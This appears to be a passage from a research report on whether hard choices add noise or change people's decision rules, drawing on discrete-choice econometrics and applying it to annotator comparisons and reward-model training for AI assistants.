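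A toolbox could contain two to five of ten rules, which gives 627 possible toolboxes. Georgalos and Nabil fitted all 627 to each person's choices. In the first round of choices, a toolbox was the best model for 41 of the 80 people. The most common rules protected against the worst outcome, for example by picking the option with the highest minimum payout.

The toolboxes also predicted the second round well. Georgalos and Nabil report that a toolbox predicted best for 56 people, but their totals for the four kinds of model add up to 84 instead of 80. Their breakdown of how people moved between models from one comparison to the other gives 52, which corrects the total. When they instead fitted the models to two-thirds of the first-round choices and predicted the rest, a toolbox was best for 62 people.

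These results suggest that simple rules describe many people's choices between such lotteries better than the utility models do, but the comparison favours the toolboxes in several ways:

- Equal average payouts remove the most obvious reason for preferring one lottery to another. Someone who would normally take the better lottery has to choose on some other basis.
- There were 627 toolboxes and three utility models. Georgalos and Nabil note that the same person's best toolbox can contain different rules in the two comparisons, so the toolboxes apparently had 627 chances to predict each person's second round.
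- The toolboxes assume that mistakes are equally likely in every choice, while the utility models assume that they are more likely when the lotteries have similar utilities. Someone who calculates utilities but presses the wrong button at random might fit a toolbox better.

*Shift in strategy or error* classifies people's strategies under several assumptions about error. It describes a fixed rate of mistakes as perhaps the simplest of these assumptions.

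Georgalos and Nabil conclude that people resort to simple rules when choices are extremely complex. However, in their toolboxes, each rule has the same probability in every choice, whether the lotteries have one outcome or 27. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) lets each rule's share depend on the pair of lotteries.

One of Georgalos and Nabil's robustness checks comes closer to testing the effect of complexity. To compare only lotteries whose payouts were similarly skewed, they dropped every choice that included the sure payout, along with some others. A toolbox was then the best model for 61 people in the first round, up from 41. We would expect this increase if people relied more on simple rules when neither option was simple. But the check also cut the number of choices per person from 27 to 14, which makes it easier for one of 627 toolboxes to fit well by luck.

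## Can choices alone tell noise from a change of rule?

Latent-class models leave open whether a class represents a rule, a set of tastes or a level of noise. As Hess and Rose emphasise in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, a logit model can be used to estimate only the product of the scale μ and the weights β. If the estimated weight on price is smaller in hard questions than in easy ones, people may care less about price in the hard questions, choose more noisily, or both.

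Several weights together are more informative than one, because extra noise shrinks them all by the same factor. A change of rule usually doesn't.

### Comparing weights between easy and hard questions

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this into a test in 1993. The researcher fits one logit model to the answers from easy questions and another to the answers from hard ones. A joint model then forces the weights for the hard questions to equal the weights for the easy questions multiplied by a single number, the relative scale. If the joint model fits much worse than the two separate models, the weights aren't proportional, and a uniform increase in noise can't explain the difference.

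Suppose a survey describes products by quality, price and length of warranty. The table shows the weights from easy questions and two possible results for hard questions.

| Attribute | Easy | Hard, passes | Ratio to easy | Hard, fails | Ratio to easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Price | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warranty | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

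People would still pay $2 for a point of quality when the weights pass the test, but their apparent willingness to pay rises to $12 when the weights fail.

Estimates are never exactly proportional, so the test has to allow for sampling error. Its statistic is twice the log-likelihood lost by forcing the weights to be proportional. The separate models have six weights, while the joint model has three weights and the relative scale, which is two fewer parameters. If the weights really are proportional, the statistic should therefore exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. If every weight has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the failing column gives a statistic of about 16. With a quarter as many answers, the standard errors double and the statistic drops to about 4, so the same weights would pass even though the weight on price has fallen by 90%.

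A failed test doesn't show which weight changed. The scale may have fallen to 0.6 while people gave price a sixth of its former importance, or it may have fallen to 0.1 while people gave quality and warranty six times their former importance. Both descriptions predict exactly the same choices. Davis, Burton and Kragt use two discrete choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* to show that reported weights depend on arbitrary decisions about which description to use, and they give examples of papers that overlooked the problem.

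The test can also fail when nobody has changed how they decide. Suppose half the respondents have weights of 2 on quality and 0.5 on price, and the other half have weights of 0.5 on quality and 2 on price. If hard questions halve the scale only for the second group, the average weight falls from 1.25 to 1.125 on quality and from 1.25 to 0.75 on price. A single logit model fitted to everyone's answers would show roughly this pattern, and price would seem to have lost importance relative to quality.

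Researchers who estimate only the scale don't test whether the weights stay proportional. *Effects of task complexity and time pressure on activity-travel choices* reports that complex tasks and time pressure lead to a smaller scale, and describes this as more random behaviour. That description is fair if the weights stayed proportional.

### A change of rule that passes as noise

Proportional weights don't rule out a change of rule either. Suppose everyone weighs quality against price in easy questions, but in hard questions half the people always choose the better product and the other half always choose the cheaper one. If every hard question pairs a better product with a cheaper one, the group splits 50–50 each time, however large the differences in quality and price. A logit model can fit these answers only by setting both weights to zero, as it would if everyone chose at random.

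Zero weights are proportional to any other weights, so the hard questions pass the test perfectly, with a relative scale of zero. Everyone had changed their rule and was following the new one without noise, but an analyst would conclude that people had started choosing at random.

Adding a question where one product is both better and cheaper can catch the mistake. Everyone who chooses by quality or price will pick that product, while people who choose at random will pick it only half the time. Survey designers have little reason to include such questions, because the answers provide almost no information about trade-offs.

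Another way is to ask the same question twice. In the example, each person gives the same answer both times. Under pure noise, only half of them would. More generally, if person n picks the better product with probability p_n and the group splits evenly, then

share of matching answers = 1/2 + 2·Var(p_n)

where Var(p_n) is the variance of these probabilities between people. It is zero if everybody tosses a coin, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 if everybody has a fixed answer.

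Intermediate results are harder to interpret. If 80% of answers match, 60% of people may follow a fixed rule while the other 40% toss a coin, or everyone may lean towards one of the products and pick it about 89% of the time. Asking a third time doesn't help, because both accounts predict that 70% of people will give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time would help only in a very large sample, because the accounts predict that 65% and 62% of people, respectively, will give four identical answers.

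Repeating questions is more useful for comparing easy questions with hard ones. If the group splits more evenly on hard questions and people also contradict themselves more when asked again, at least some of the change comes from within each person. The experiments on lotteries and phone plans found more contradictions in hard choices. If the group splits more evenly but contradictions don't increase, people have probably settled on different answers.

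But giving the same answer each time doesn't necessarily mean that a person is following a rule, because they may have strong tastes or remember what they said before. And a person who picks a rule at random for each question, as the toolbox models assume, will contradict themselves even if they follow each rule perfectly. Contradictions therefore show that something varies within a person, but it could be the rule they use.

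### Noise that passes as a separate class

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and find different tastes where there is mainly noise. Sawtooth Software's *Scale Constraints*, a manual page for its latent-class program, warns that standard latent-class analysis sometimes forms groups that differ mostly in response error and little in preferences.

*An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments* (Magidson, 2018) gives an example from a survey about healthcare reform. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw seven or eight principles, such as equity and value for money, and picked the most and least important. A standard model with four classes put 39% of respondents in a class whose weights were all small. The standard deviation of the weights across the principles was 0.35 in this class, compared with 1.09 to 1.37 in the other three.

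Magidson then fixed every weight in that class at zero, as if its members chose at random. The log-likelihood fell by 33 points, but the model had 14 fewer parameters. Its BIC improved slightly, from 21,099.5 to 21,091.0, so there was little reason to think that the class had distinctive tastes.

Rather than treat these people as having no preferences, Magidson and Vermunt had proposed scale-adjusted latent classes in 2007. Each person belongs to a preference class k and also to a scale class s. The weight of principle j is then

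exp(λ_s)·β_jk

with λ fixed at zero in the first scale class. People in the same preference class rank the principles in the same way, but some of them follow the ranking more consistently than others.

With three preference classes and three scale classes, the multipliers in the healthcare survey are 1, 0.53 and 0.14. The table shows how often two of the preference classes would choose value for money over equity if these were the only two principles available.

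| Scale class | Multiplier | Class that favours value for money | Class that favours equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most certain | 1 | 99% | 3% |
| Middle | 0.53 | 91% | 14% |
| Least certain | 0.14 | 65% | 38% |

Adding the scale classes to the model with three preference classes raised its log-likelihood by 226 points with only four more parameters. The least certain class contains 31.4% of respondents. Magidson says the model can still assign them to the preference class that best fits their answers, but the last row suggests that doing so with any confidence requires many answers.

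The number of preference classes was still unclear after the scale adjustment. The BIC kept improving up to six classes, the most for which Magidson reports it. He chose three because the gains in fit slowed at about that point and because three classes matched the health economist Terry Flynn's earlier description of groups that value equity, efficiency or investment in future health.

### The critics of scale-adjusted classes

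Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, reject the claim that this method separates scale from preference. A standard latent-class model can already represent noisier people as a class whose weights are all smaller by the same proportion. Crossing three preference classes with three scale classes produces nine classes, so the model fits better partly because it is more flexible. Nine unrestricted classes would be more flexible still, but they would need 134 parameters in the healthcare example. Magidson's version needs 48, so it at least describes the answers compactly.

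The more serious objection is that the scale classes may measure more than noise. Hess and Train give the example of people buying appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, so the weights on the two rise and fall together across people. Buyers who dislike borrowing want the rebate but not the loan, which has the opposite effect. Differences in noise also make the weights rise and fall together. If the overall correlation is 0.3, the choices can't reveal how much of it comes from each source. A model that allows only for differences in scale will attribute as much of the correlation as it can to scale.

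A low scale means that factors outside the model influence someone's choices strongly compared with the factors inside it, so it may not indicate confusion. For example, a respondent who always ticked the first principle on the list would probably end up in the least certain class of the healthcare survey, even though they were following a consistent rule.

Other researchers argue that people's weights differ largely because some people choose more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* makes the case for this view and compares models with and without such differences in randomness on ten data sets. Hess and Train reply that a better fit from the models with these differences shows only that weights are correlated. They add that when Keane and Wasi compared several models on ten data sets in 2013, different assumptions about correlation worked best in different data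 sets.

This dispute is about differences between people that researchers have to infer from their answers. Difficulty is easier to study because researchers can observe or control it. Hess and Rose say their criticism does not apply to models that tie the scale to measured features of the question, such as Swait and Adamowicz's. They caution that unmodelled differences in weights can still appear as differences in scale in such models, as in the example where only the price-minded respondents became noisier.

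### Letting complexity change everything at once

If complexity can affect both noise and weights, a model that allows only one of them to change will overstate the change in that one. Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest (2012), in *Complexity effects in choice experiment-based models*, therefore examined several effects together. They studied complexity arising from the number of options, the number of attributes, and how close the most attractive options were in utility, and they also considered how long each person took to decide. They looked at how well a model predicts choices, both at the complexity level of the original data and at other levels.

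Complexity and decision time affected the amount of error, but also people's decision strategy and the systematic part of utility. Dellaert and colleagues included these effects in a complexity-adjusted mixed logit model, where "mixed" means that weights can differ between people. They used the model to predict market shares under different complexity conditions.

Their results count against both the idea that hard questions only add noise and the idea that they only change the rule. The results matter to firms because a survey may show three products when a shop stocks thirty. If extra options only add noise, the firm can correct its forecast by lowering the scale parameter, but if they also change the utilities, a different product may rank first.

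Separating the effects still requires an assumption. If the scale μ and all the weights β_k can vary freely with complexity C, they enter the model only as the products μ(C)·β_k(C), so halving the scale while doubling every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. The researcher has to restrict at least one weight, for example by holding it constant, and a different restriction could reclassify some of the "error" as a change in utility. Forecasts of market shares depend only on the products, so they can be accurate even when the effects are misclassified.

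Decision time is also hard to interpret, because respondents choose how long to spend. If people who take longer decide differently, the extra thought may have changed their decisions, or they may have taken longer because they were unsure what they wanted.

### Rules that are too similar to tell apart

Assigning different decision rules to the classes, as Hess and colleagues did for travellers, avoids some of the problems with scale, but it works only if the rules lead to different choices in the questions people answered. Latent-class models have sometimes had difficulty finding distinct classes. In *Quantifying behavioural difference in latent class models to assess empirical identifiability*, González-Valdés, Heydecker and Ortúzar (2022) developed a way to measure how differently the classes behave and applied it to mixtures of decision rules. Researchers can use this measure to judge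 whether a particular data set can identify the classes.

In the conflicted near tie from earlier in the report, elimination by aspects predicted a 52.6% share for product A, and a logit model at half scale predicted 52.5%. Telling the two models apart would take more than half a million answers. In the easy near tie, where A was slightly better and cost the same, elimination by aspects predicted 100% for A and the logit model still predicted 52.5%, so ten answers would usually be enough.

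Kops and Pasichnichenko (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, consider an analyst who sees only the combined choices of a population and makes minimal assumptions about how each type of person chooses. They prove that the analyst can identify the types if and only if the types behave differently enough from one another.

Some rules are also special cases of a weighted sum. Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015), in *Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, therefore do not model noncompensatory rules separately. Suppose three attributes are each good or bad, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. An advantage on the first attribute outweighs the other two combined, and an advantage on the second outweighs the third. Someone who adds up these weights will always choose the same option as someone who follows a lexicographic rule, so no number of questions about these attributes could distinguish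 them.

Even when the rules do differ, one person's answers may be too few to tell them apart. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues fitted a model with classes of respondents whose choices were dominated by one attribute. A respondent had to follow an attribute in 8 to 10 questions, depending on the attribute, before the model gave them a 50% chance of belonging to that attribute's class. MacDonald and colleagues warn against using the same cut-off for every attribute.

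Researchers have also looked for several rules within the same person. Gonzalez Valdés and Raveau (2018), in *Identifying the presence of heterogeneous discrete choice heuristics at an individual level*, report that their model detected both utility maximisation and satisficing (accepting an option that is good enough) in real data. But a model can detect only the rules its designer included. Hancock and Hess (2021), in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, observe that mixing decision rules often improves the fit substantially, but question what the mixtures uncover. The travel surveys gave a reason for doubt, because the lexicographic classes shrank by half once the other travellers' weights could differ.

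### What timing and eye movements add

Evidence from outside the choices can help separate scale from weights. Hess and Rose accept that this should be possible when the model also links the scale to other measurements, such as people's ratings of how sure they are. If people are less sure in hard questions and their weights shrink in proportion, extra noise becomes a more convincing explanation.

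Response times are easy to collect in an online survey. People who use a shortcut should often answer faster than people who weigh everything, so a quick answer to a hard question could indicate a change of rule. It could also come from someone whose strong tastes made the question easy. Slow answers are just as ambiguous. In the accumulation model of deferral, a near tie takes longer because neither option gains a lead quickly, even though the person's procedure hasn't changed.

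Eye-tracking can show that someone never compared two prices, but it can't show why, or whether someone who looked at both prices used them. Combining it with response times and repeated questions would give stronger evidence. If people stop looking at prices in hard questions, answer faster and give the same answer when asked again, noise is a poor explanation for all three.

### Experiments with a right answer

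Researchers can avoid arguments about taste by setting a task where one option pays the most. If difficulty only adds noise, people should make more mistakes on harder choices, but they should choose two equally bad options equally often. A change of rule may lead them to choose one of those bad options more often than the other.

Kalaycı and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *Complexity and biases*, tested this with imaginary loans. Participants earned the benefit of the loan they chose minus its cost, and each loan had three possible costs to choose from. Before rescaling, the loans had these values:

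| Loan | Benefit | Lowest cost | Best payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 73 | 43 | 30 |
| Medium | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| Low | 61 | 31 | 30 |

In the simple version, the screen showed every benefit and cost as a single number. In the complex versions, participants had to calculate either the costs or the benefits. To calculate a cost, for example, they added a standard fee to a percentage of some amount and subtracted a bonus. They had a calculator and two minutes to choose a loan. The 63 participants in the main sessions faced each version four times.

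| Version | High | Medium (correct) | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 11% | 84% | 6% |
| Complex benefits | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| Complex costs | 39% | 46% | 15% |

High and Low pay the same, so a logit model based on payoffs predicts that more noise will increase both shares equally and never push either above a third. When the costs were complex, High gained 28 percentage points and Low gained 9. Kalaycı and Serra-Garcia conclude that people focused on the benefits because those were easier to read. A constant preference for large loans can't explain this, because extra noise should make that preference matter less, but High went from being chosen about twice as often as Low to 2.6 times as often.

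When the benefits were complex, High gained 12 points and Low gained 4. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), so Kalaycı and Serra-Garcia could not rule out random mistakes. But a moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample of 63 people.

The two kinds of complexity slowed people down about equally but led to different patterns of mistakes, so response times wouldn't have revealed the difference. Participants took 57 seconds on average in the simple version, 90 when the benefits were complex, and 93 when the costs were complex.

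In other sessions, only the High loan had complex costs. Its share rose from 4% to 22%, while Low stayed at 4%. Noise could produce this seemingly clearer bias if people misjudge only the loan that is hard to evaluate. Overestimating High's value can lead them to choose it by mistake, but if they underestimate it they still choose Medium, which is correct. Lopsided mistakes are better evidence against noise when all the options are equally hard to evaluate, as in the main sessions.

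Even when we know the right answer, we can't tell exactly which rule people used. Perhaps 24% of participants, the difference between High's share and Low's, looked only at the benefit when costs were complex, while everyone else made random mistakes. Or perhaps most people considered the costs but gave them too little weight. Kalaycı and Serra-Garcia did test whether people picked High because they chose a loan first and its cost later. When another 51 participants made both choices on one screen, the pattern with complex costs was the same.

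The bias also changed with practice. The first time participants faced complex costs, 58% chose High and 8% chose Low, compared with 27% and 10% in the simple version. By the fourth time, 24% chose High and 17% chose Low, compared with 5% and 2%. The complex version therefore raised High by 19 points and Low by 15, which is close to what noise would produce, although Kalaycı and Serra-Garcia describe the bias as robust across the repetitions. Each percentage is based on only about 63 choices, so the exact size of the remaining bias is uncertain. The early choices fit the noise hypothesis much less well than the late ones, and combining all four rounds would hide how much the kind of mistake changed.

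## What happens to a reward model if a rule settles the near ties?

Developers of AI assistants often have no right answer to check against, so they ask people, called annotators, to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. They fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the assistant to write answers that the model scores highly. If annotators settle close comparisons by a rule, the model's scores will reflect that rule as if it were part of what people value.

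### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual link between these numbers and people's choices, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

This is the logit model for two options, with r in place of V and the scale fixed at 1. It has the usual limitation that choices let us estimate the difference in reward only relative to the noise, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*.

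To fit the model, developers minimise the sum of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. Each time A wins, the fitting procedure pushes r_A − r_B up in proportion to 1 − σ(r_A − r_B). Each time B wins, it pushes the difference down in proportion to σ(r_A − r_B). If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the pushes balance when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, which means that

fitted difference = ln(p/(1 − p))

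In the conflicted near tie from earlier, A was better than B by 0.2 and won 55% of the time. Putting 55% into this formula gives 0.2 again, so the reward model recovers the true difference if annotators behave as the logit model assumes.

Developers rarely have many judgments of the same pair. Most prompts in the training data that Khorasani and colleagues used came with only one distinct pair of answers. A reward model therefore has to learn from features that different pairs share, such as the answers' accuracy, length or layout, and an error it learns from close pairs can carry over to others that aren't close. Direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, normally uses the same formula and has the same problem.

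### Coin tosses and a quality rule

Suppose 70% of the answers about the conflicted pair come from weighing quality against price, and 30% from going by quality alone. A wins 55% of the first group and all of the second, which gives it just over 68% overall. The fitted difference is then 0.78, almost four times the true one.

By comparison, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models careless annotators as people who sometimes toss a coin and otherwise answer with the usual probabilities. If 30% of the answers are coin tosses, A's share falls to 53.5% and the fitted difference falls to 0.14, which is too small. A still comes out ahead because noise alone can't reverse the order of two options.

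The quality rule can reverse the order, as we can see by making A more expensive.

| A's disadvantage on price | True difference | Fitted, 30% toss a coin | Fitted, 30% go by quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.26 |
| 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.96 | −0.29 |

In the first row, the rule exaggerates A's lead but doesn't change which option ranks first, so it wouldn't matter to a developer who only wanted to pick the better of the two. In the second row, B is better but the reward model scores A higher. When 30% of the answers follow quality, A can be up to 0.92 worse than B and still get the higher score. At that limit, the reward model treats a point of quality as worth 2.92 points of price, while people who weigh both would treat it as worth 2.

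The bias arises only if the people who follow a rule tend to favor the same attribute. If half of them went by quality and half by price, their choices on near ties would be equivalent to coin tosses in the reward model's training data.

### Why more labels do not help

More answers reduce the sampling error in the fitted difference, but not the bias. With 25 answers, a 95% confidence interval around 0.78 runs from about −0.07 to 1.62, which includes the true value of 0.2. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.73 to 0.82, which excludes the true value.

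Choosing the comparisons carefully may make things worse. Human answers are expensive, so developers can use active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to pick the next question. Programs commonly pick the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict with the current model. These pairs are near ties, which are the most informative questions, as in an efficient survey.

Suppose annotators use the quality rule for 30% of near ties and never otherwise. If near ties make up 10% of a random set, the rule produces 3% of the labels. If the program raises the share of near ties to 80%, the rule produces 24%. Raising the share also removes most of the clear comparisons that might have shown how people really trade quality against price.

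The program may also select the wrong pairs. It searches for pairs that the fitted model rates as even, but if annotators use the rule over a wide enough range, A is really 0.92 worse in those pairs. Annotators will split evenly on them, as the fitted model predicts, so their answers will seem to confirm the model's mistake.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, ran simulations that bear on this argument. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning, using simulated people whose preferences they knew. One kind picks the comparison closest to the current model's dividing line between the two answers, and the other picks questions using a Bayesian measure of how informative each would be.

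When the simulated person answered more randomly the closer the options were, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questions. When the person decided in a way the fitted model couldn't represent, such as using a decision tree when the model was a weighted sum, active learning lost its advantage, and it did about as well as random questions if the mismatch was large. The fitted model can at best settle on the closest weighted sum, which still predicts many choices wrongly.

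Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who simplified their preferences after the first few questions. The Bayesian method recovered well when the options had few features. When the options had many features and preferences changed drastically, both methods did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse, because they had relied on the earlier answers. None of these simulations included someone who switches to a rule only when the options are close. They support the general point that active learning copes better with noise than with a wrong model of how people decide, but nobody has measured the 3% and 24% calculated above.

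### How consistent are annotators when answers are close?

Many developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer the answer they picked. Khorasani and colleagues cite 2023 work by Touvron and others at Meta as an early use of these ratings in training. In most data sets, a rating of "slightly better" is the closest available sign that the annotator saw a near tie.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The answers were to questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, and in each pair, one was written with access to personal information about the participant and the other without.

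| First answer | Pairs | Preferred the same answer again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 75 | 68.0% |

For slight preferences, people repeated their answer 58.6% of the time, not far above the 50% that coin tosses would give. It is therefore unlikely that nearly everyone was following a fixed rule, but a minority could have been. In the worked example, where 30% go by quality, people would repeat their answer about 65% of the time. That is within one standard error of the observed rate, since the standard error with only 29 pairs is about 9 percentage points. The gap between slight and strong preferences isn't statistically significant.

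The researchers dealt with the inconsistency by training their reward model only on the strong preferences, which left 291 pairs. Whatever happens in close comparisons therefore can't affect the model, but it also learns nothing from them.

Khorasani and colleagues checked a much larger data set, HelpSteer3, in which several annotators judge the same answers. They compared 7,165 votes with the direction the other annotators favoured. Agreement was 96% when the preference was weak and 100% when it was moderate or strong. These figures are misleadingly high for our purposes, because Khorasani and colleagues counted a vote only if all the other annotators had agreed on the better answer. This excluded the pairs that split people, which are likely to include most of the near ties. They also point out that one can't tell from this pattern whether strong preferences reflect a larger difference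 in reward or less noise.

### What pulls annotators when quality is equal

If annotators do fall back on a rule, they may use an attribute they can see without reading closely, such as length or formatting, rather than the one that matters most. Suppose B deserves a score 0.2 higher than A because it is slightly more accurate, but A is laid out as a list. If annotators choose the list by rule in 30% of comparisons, A wins 61.5% of all comparisons and gets a score 0.47 higher than B, so an assistant trained on this reward model would learn to write lists.

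Measuring how much annotators rely on such features requires changing one feature while keeping everything else the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Because rewriting can change other things too, they had the model rewrite the result without the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined which version was preferred.

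On average, people slightly disliked the added features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs about vagueness and jargon, but in only about 15% of the pairs about list formatting. The models strongly favoured lists, so most of the human majorities must have favoured them too.

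This result makes it harder to believe that annotators generally pick the longer or more technical answer when the content is the same. It also shows that a reward model can overuse a feature even if annotators have no such habit. In a sample of the training data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured. Some of those answers were presumably better for other reasons, but a reward model that attributes the whole preference to structure gives it a bonus of 0.64. When two answers are otherwise equal, the model will rank the structured one higher every time, although people would choose it only about two times in three.

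Studies with weaker controls find a larger effect of length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared legal outputs that the researchers had written to different standards, and the better ones tended to be longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse output to reverse which of the two was longer, then asked returning annotators to judge again. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better output. They don't call this a bias, because a good legal answer may need extra length to cover unusual cases and finer points of reasoning.

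*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) covers 137,113 contests on compar:IA, a French site where people vote between two chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models were competing and for other formatting. In an otherwise even contest, that raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. This is equivalent to a bonus of 0.17 in reward, nearly as much as the difference between A and B in the quality-price pair. But the study was observational, so some of the effect may come from the content of the answers. A model may use more bold when an answer has more worth emphasising, and adjusting for model identity doesn't remove that.

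In an accidental test reported in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), visitors to a chatbot comparison site sometimes saw a replay of an answer that the same model had given to an earlier visitor. Replays won only 22% of 474 decisive votes against fresh answers. Identical text did worse when replayed than when fresh, and people were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. So annotators can cite content to explain a preference that came from how the answer was delivered, and their stated reasons are then a poor guide to the rule they used.

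There is little evidence on tone. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how much people liked them. But a direct style isn't the same as a confident one, so this doesn't show whether people prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one of equal quality.

None of these comparisons varied how close the answers were in quality. A bonus of 0.17 for bold text could come from people who give bold text a little weight in every comparison, or from people who ignore it unless they can't decide without it. The first group would answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and the reward model would represent their preferences correctly, even if a developer wished they cared less about bold text.

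### Do annotators change how they decide?

None of these studies shows annotators of model outputs changing their decision rule as comparisons get harder. The earlier studies of shoppers, patients and water customers can't show whether annotators do this, because the tasks are too different. Slovic's students, for example, chose by the more important attribute after they had made two options equally attractive themselves, but those options had only two attributes, with clear values. An annotator has to work out what the attributes are while reading several hundred words.

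Researchers have begun to record how annotators read. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues asked 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. All the text was blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, much as Payne's students had to open boxes to see payouts.

Annotators reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they ended up choosing. They tended to skip the later parts of answers, perhaps to save effort. They agreed less with one another when they took longer and moved back and forth more between the prompt and the answers. The longer readings suggest that many of them kept weighing the answers, like the students who thought aloud in Dhar's experiment before putting off a choice. If people usually decided hard pairs by a single feature, we might expect short readings where they disagreed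 most.

But disagreement isn't the same as difficulty, and someone can read both answers twice and then choose the longer one. De Langis and colleagues found no relationship between how similar the two answers were in meaning and how much people re-read them. However, two answers with similar meanings aren't always equally good, since a single wrong digit can make one worse, and two answers that say opposite things can be equally good.

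The eye-tracking study *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) provides no direct evidence about near ties because the researchers deliberately used the answers that earlier annotators had ranked furthest apart. They acknowledge that closer answers might not produce such clear effects.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a small study in which annotators compared answers about code on seven criteria, from the point of view of an imagined user. Several said afterwards that they skimmed and relied on heuristics when the answers were especially long. By their own account, they changed their method in response to difficulty, but the difficulty came from the amount of text, and a choice between long answers needn't be close.

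There is some evidence on the other side. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared mathematical proofs and could record a tie on each of five criteria. When two proofs were similar on a criterion, both annotators often recorded a tie independently. Their shared verdicts also sometimes went against what word counts would suggest. The researchers chose these cases because the annotators agreed, so the cases show that careful annotators can recognise a near tie, but not how often they do.

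The 30% in the worked example is therefore an assumption. To estimate it, researchers would have to vary the difference in quality between two responses while keeping the difference in length or formatting constant, and see whether length or formatting affects choices more when the responses are closer in quality.

### Hard moral choices

Researchers who want AI systems to reflect people's moral views have studied hard choices more directly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a donated kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, including six that appeared in every session. After exclusions, the first study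 had 19 participants and the second had 52.

In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated questions, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers to controversial questions at around 10% to 18% across both studies. All but five of the 52 participants changed their answer to a repeated question at least once.

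The amount of information doesn't explain the difference, because one of the easy questions had five differing features, as many as each hard question. How close the two patients were in a person's judgment explains it better. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and used it to score the patients. The closer the two scores in a hard question, the more often that person changed their answer (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in scores). People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer.

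The noise hypothesis predicts all of this. Boerstler and colleagues go further and suggest that people may have changed how they make decisions from one session to the next. They trained a separate statistical model on each session, and models from two of the same person's sessions made the same prediction about 80% of the time on average. As a baseline for someone who never changed, they also trained models on answers generated from a fixed rule, and those models agreed 89% of the time.

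The comparison isn't fair, though, because the simulated person also never made a mistake. Someone who kept the same weights but wavered over close cases would also produce models that disagreed more than 11% of the time. A fixed set of weights with a realistic amount of noise would have been a better baseline.

The hard questions also show a problem with pooling people's answers. In one, 53% of answers favoured patient A and 47% favoured B, yet individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 repetitions would reach only about 59% on this measure. So most of the even split must have come from people who were fairly sure of their answers but disagreed with one another. A reward model fitted to everyone's answers would score the patients only 0.12 apart, which looks like a near tie. A program that asks about the most uncertain pairs would pick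 this one and collect data on a disagreement between people that more answers cannot resolve.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision and reused two of these hard questions. Eight of the 20 explained at least one difficult decision by a single important feature. One said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Four others gave each patient points for favourable features and compared the totals, and at least one of them used the most important feature to break ties. Another participant said that waiting time counted for more when the patients were similar in other ways.

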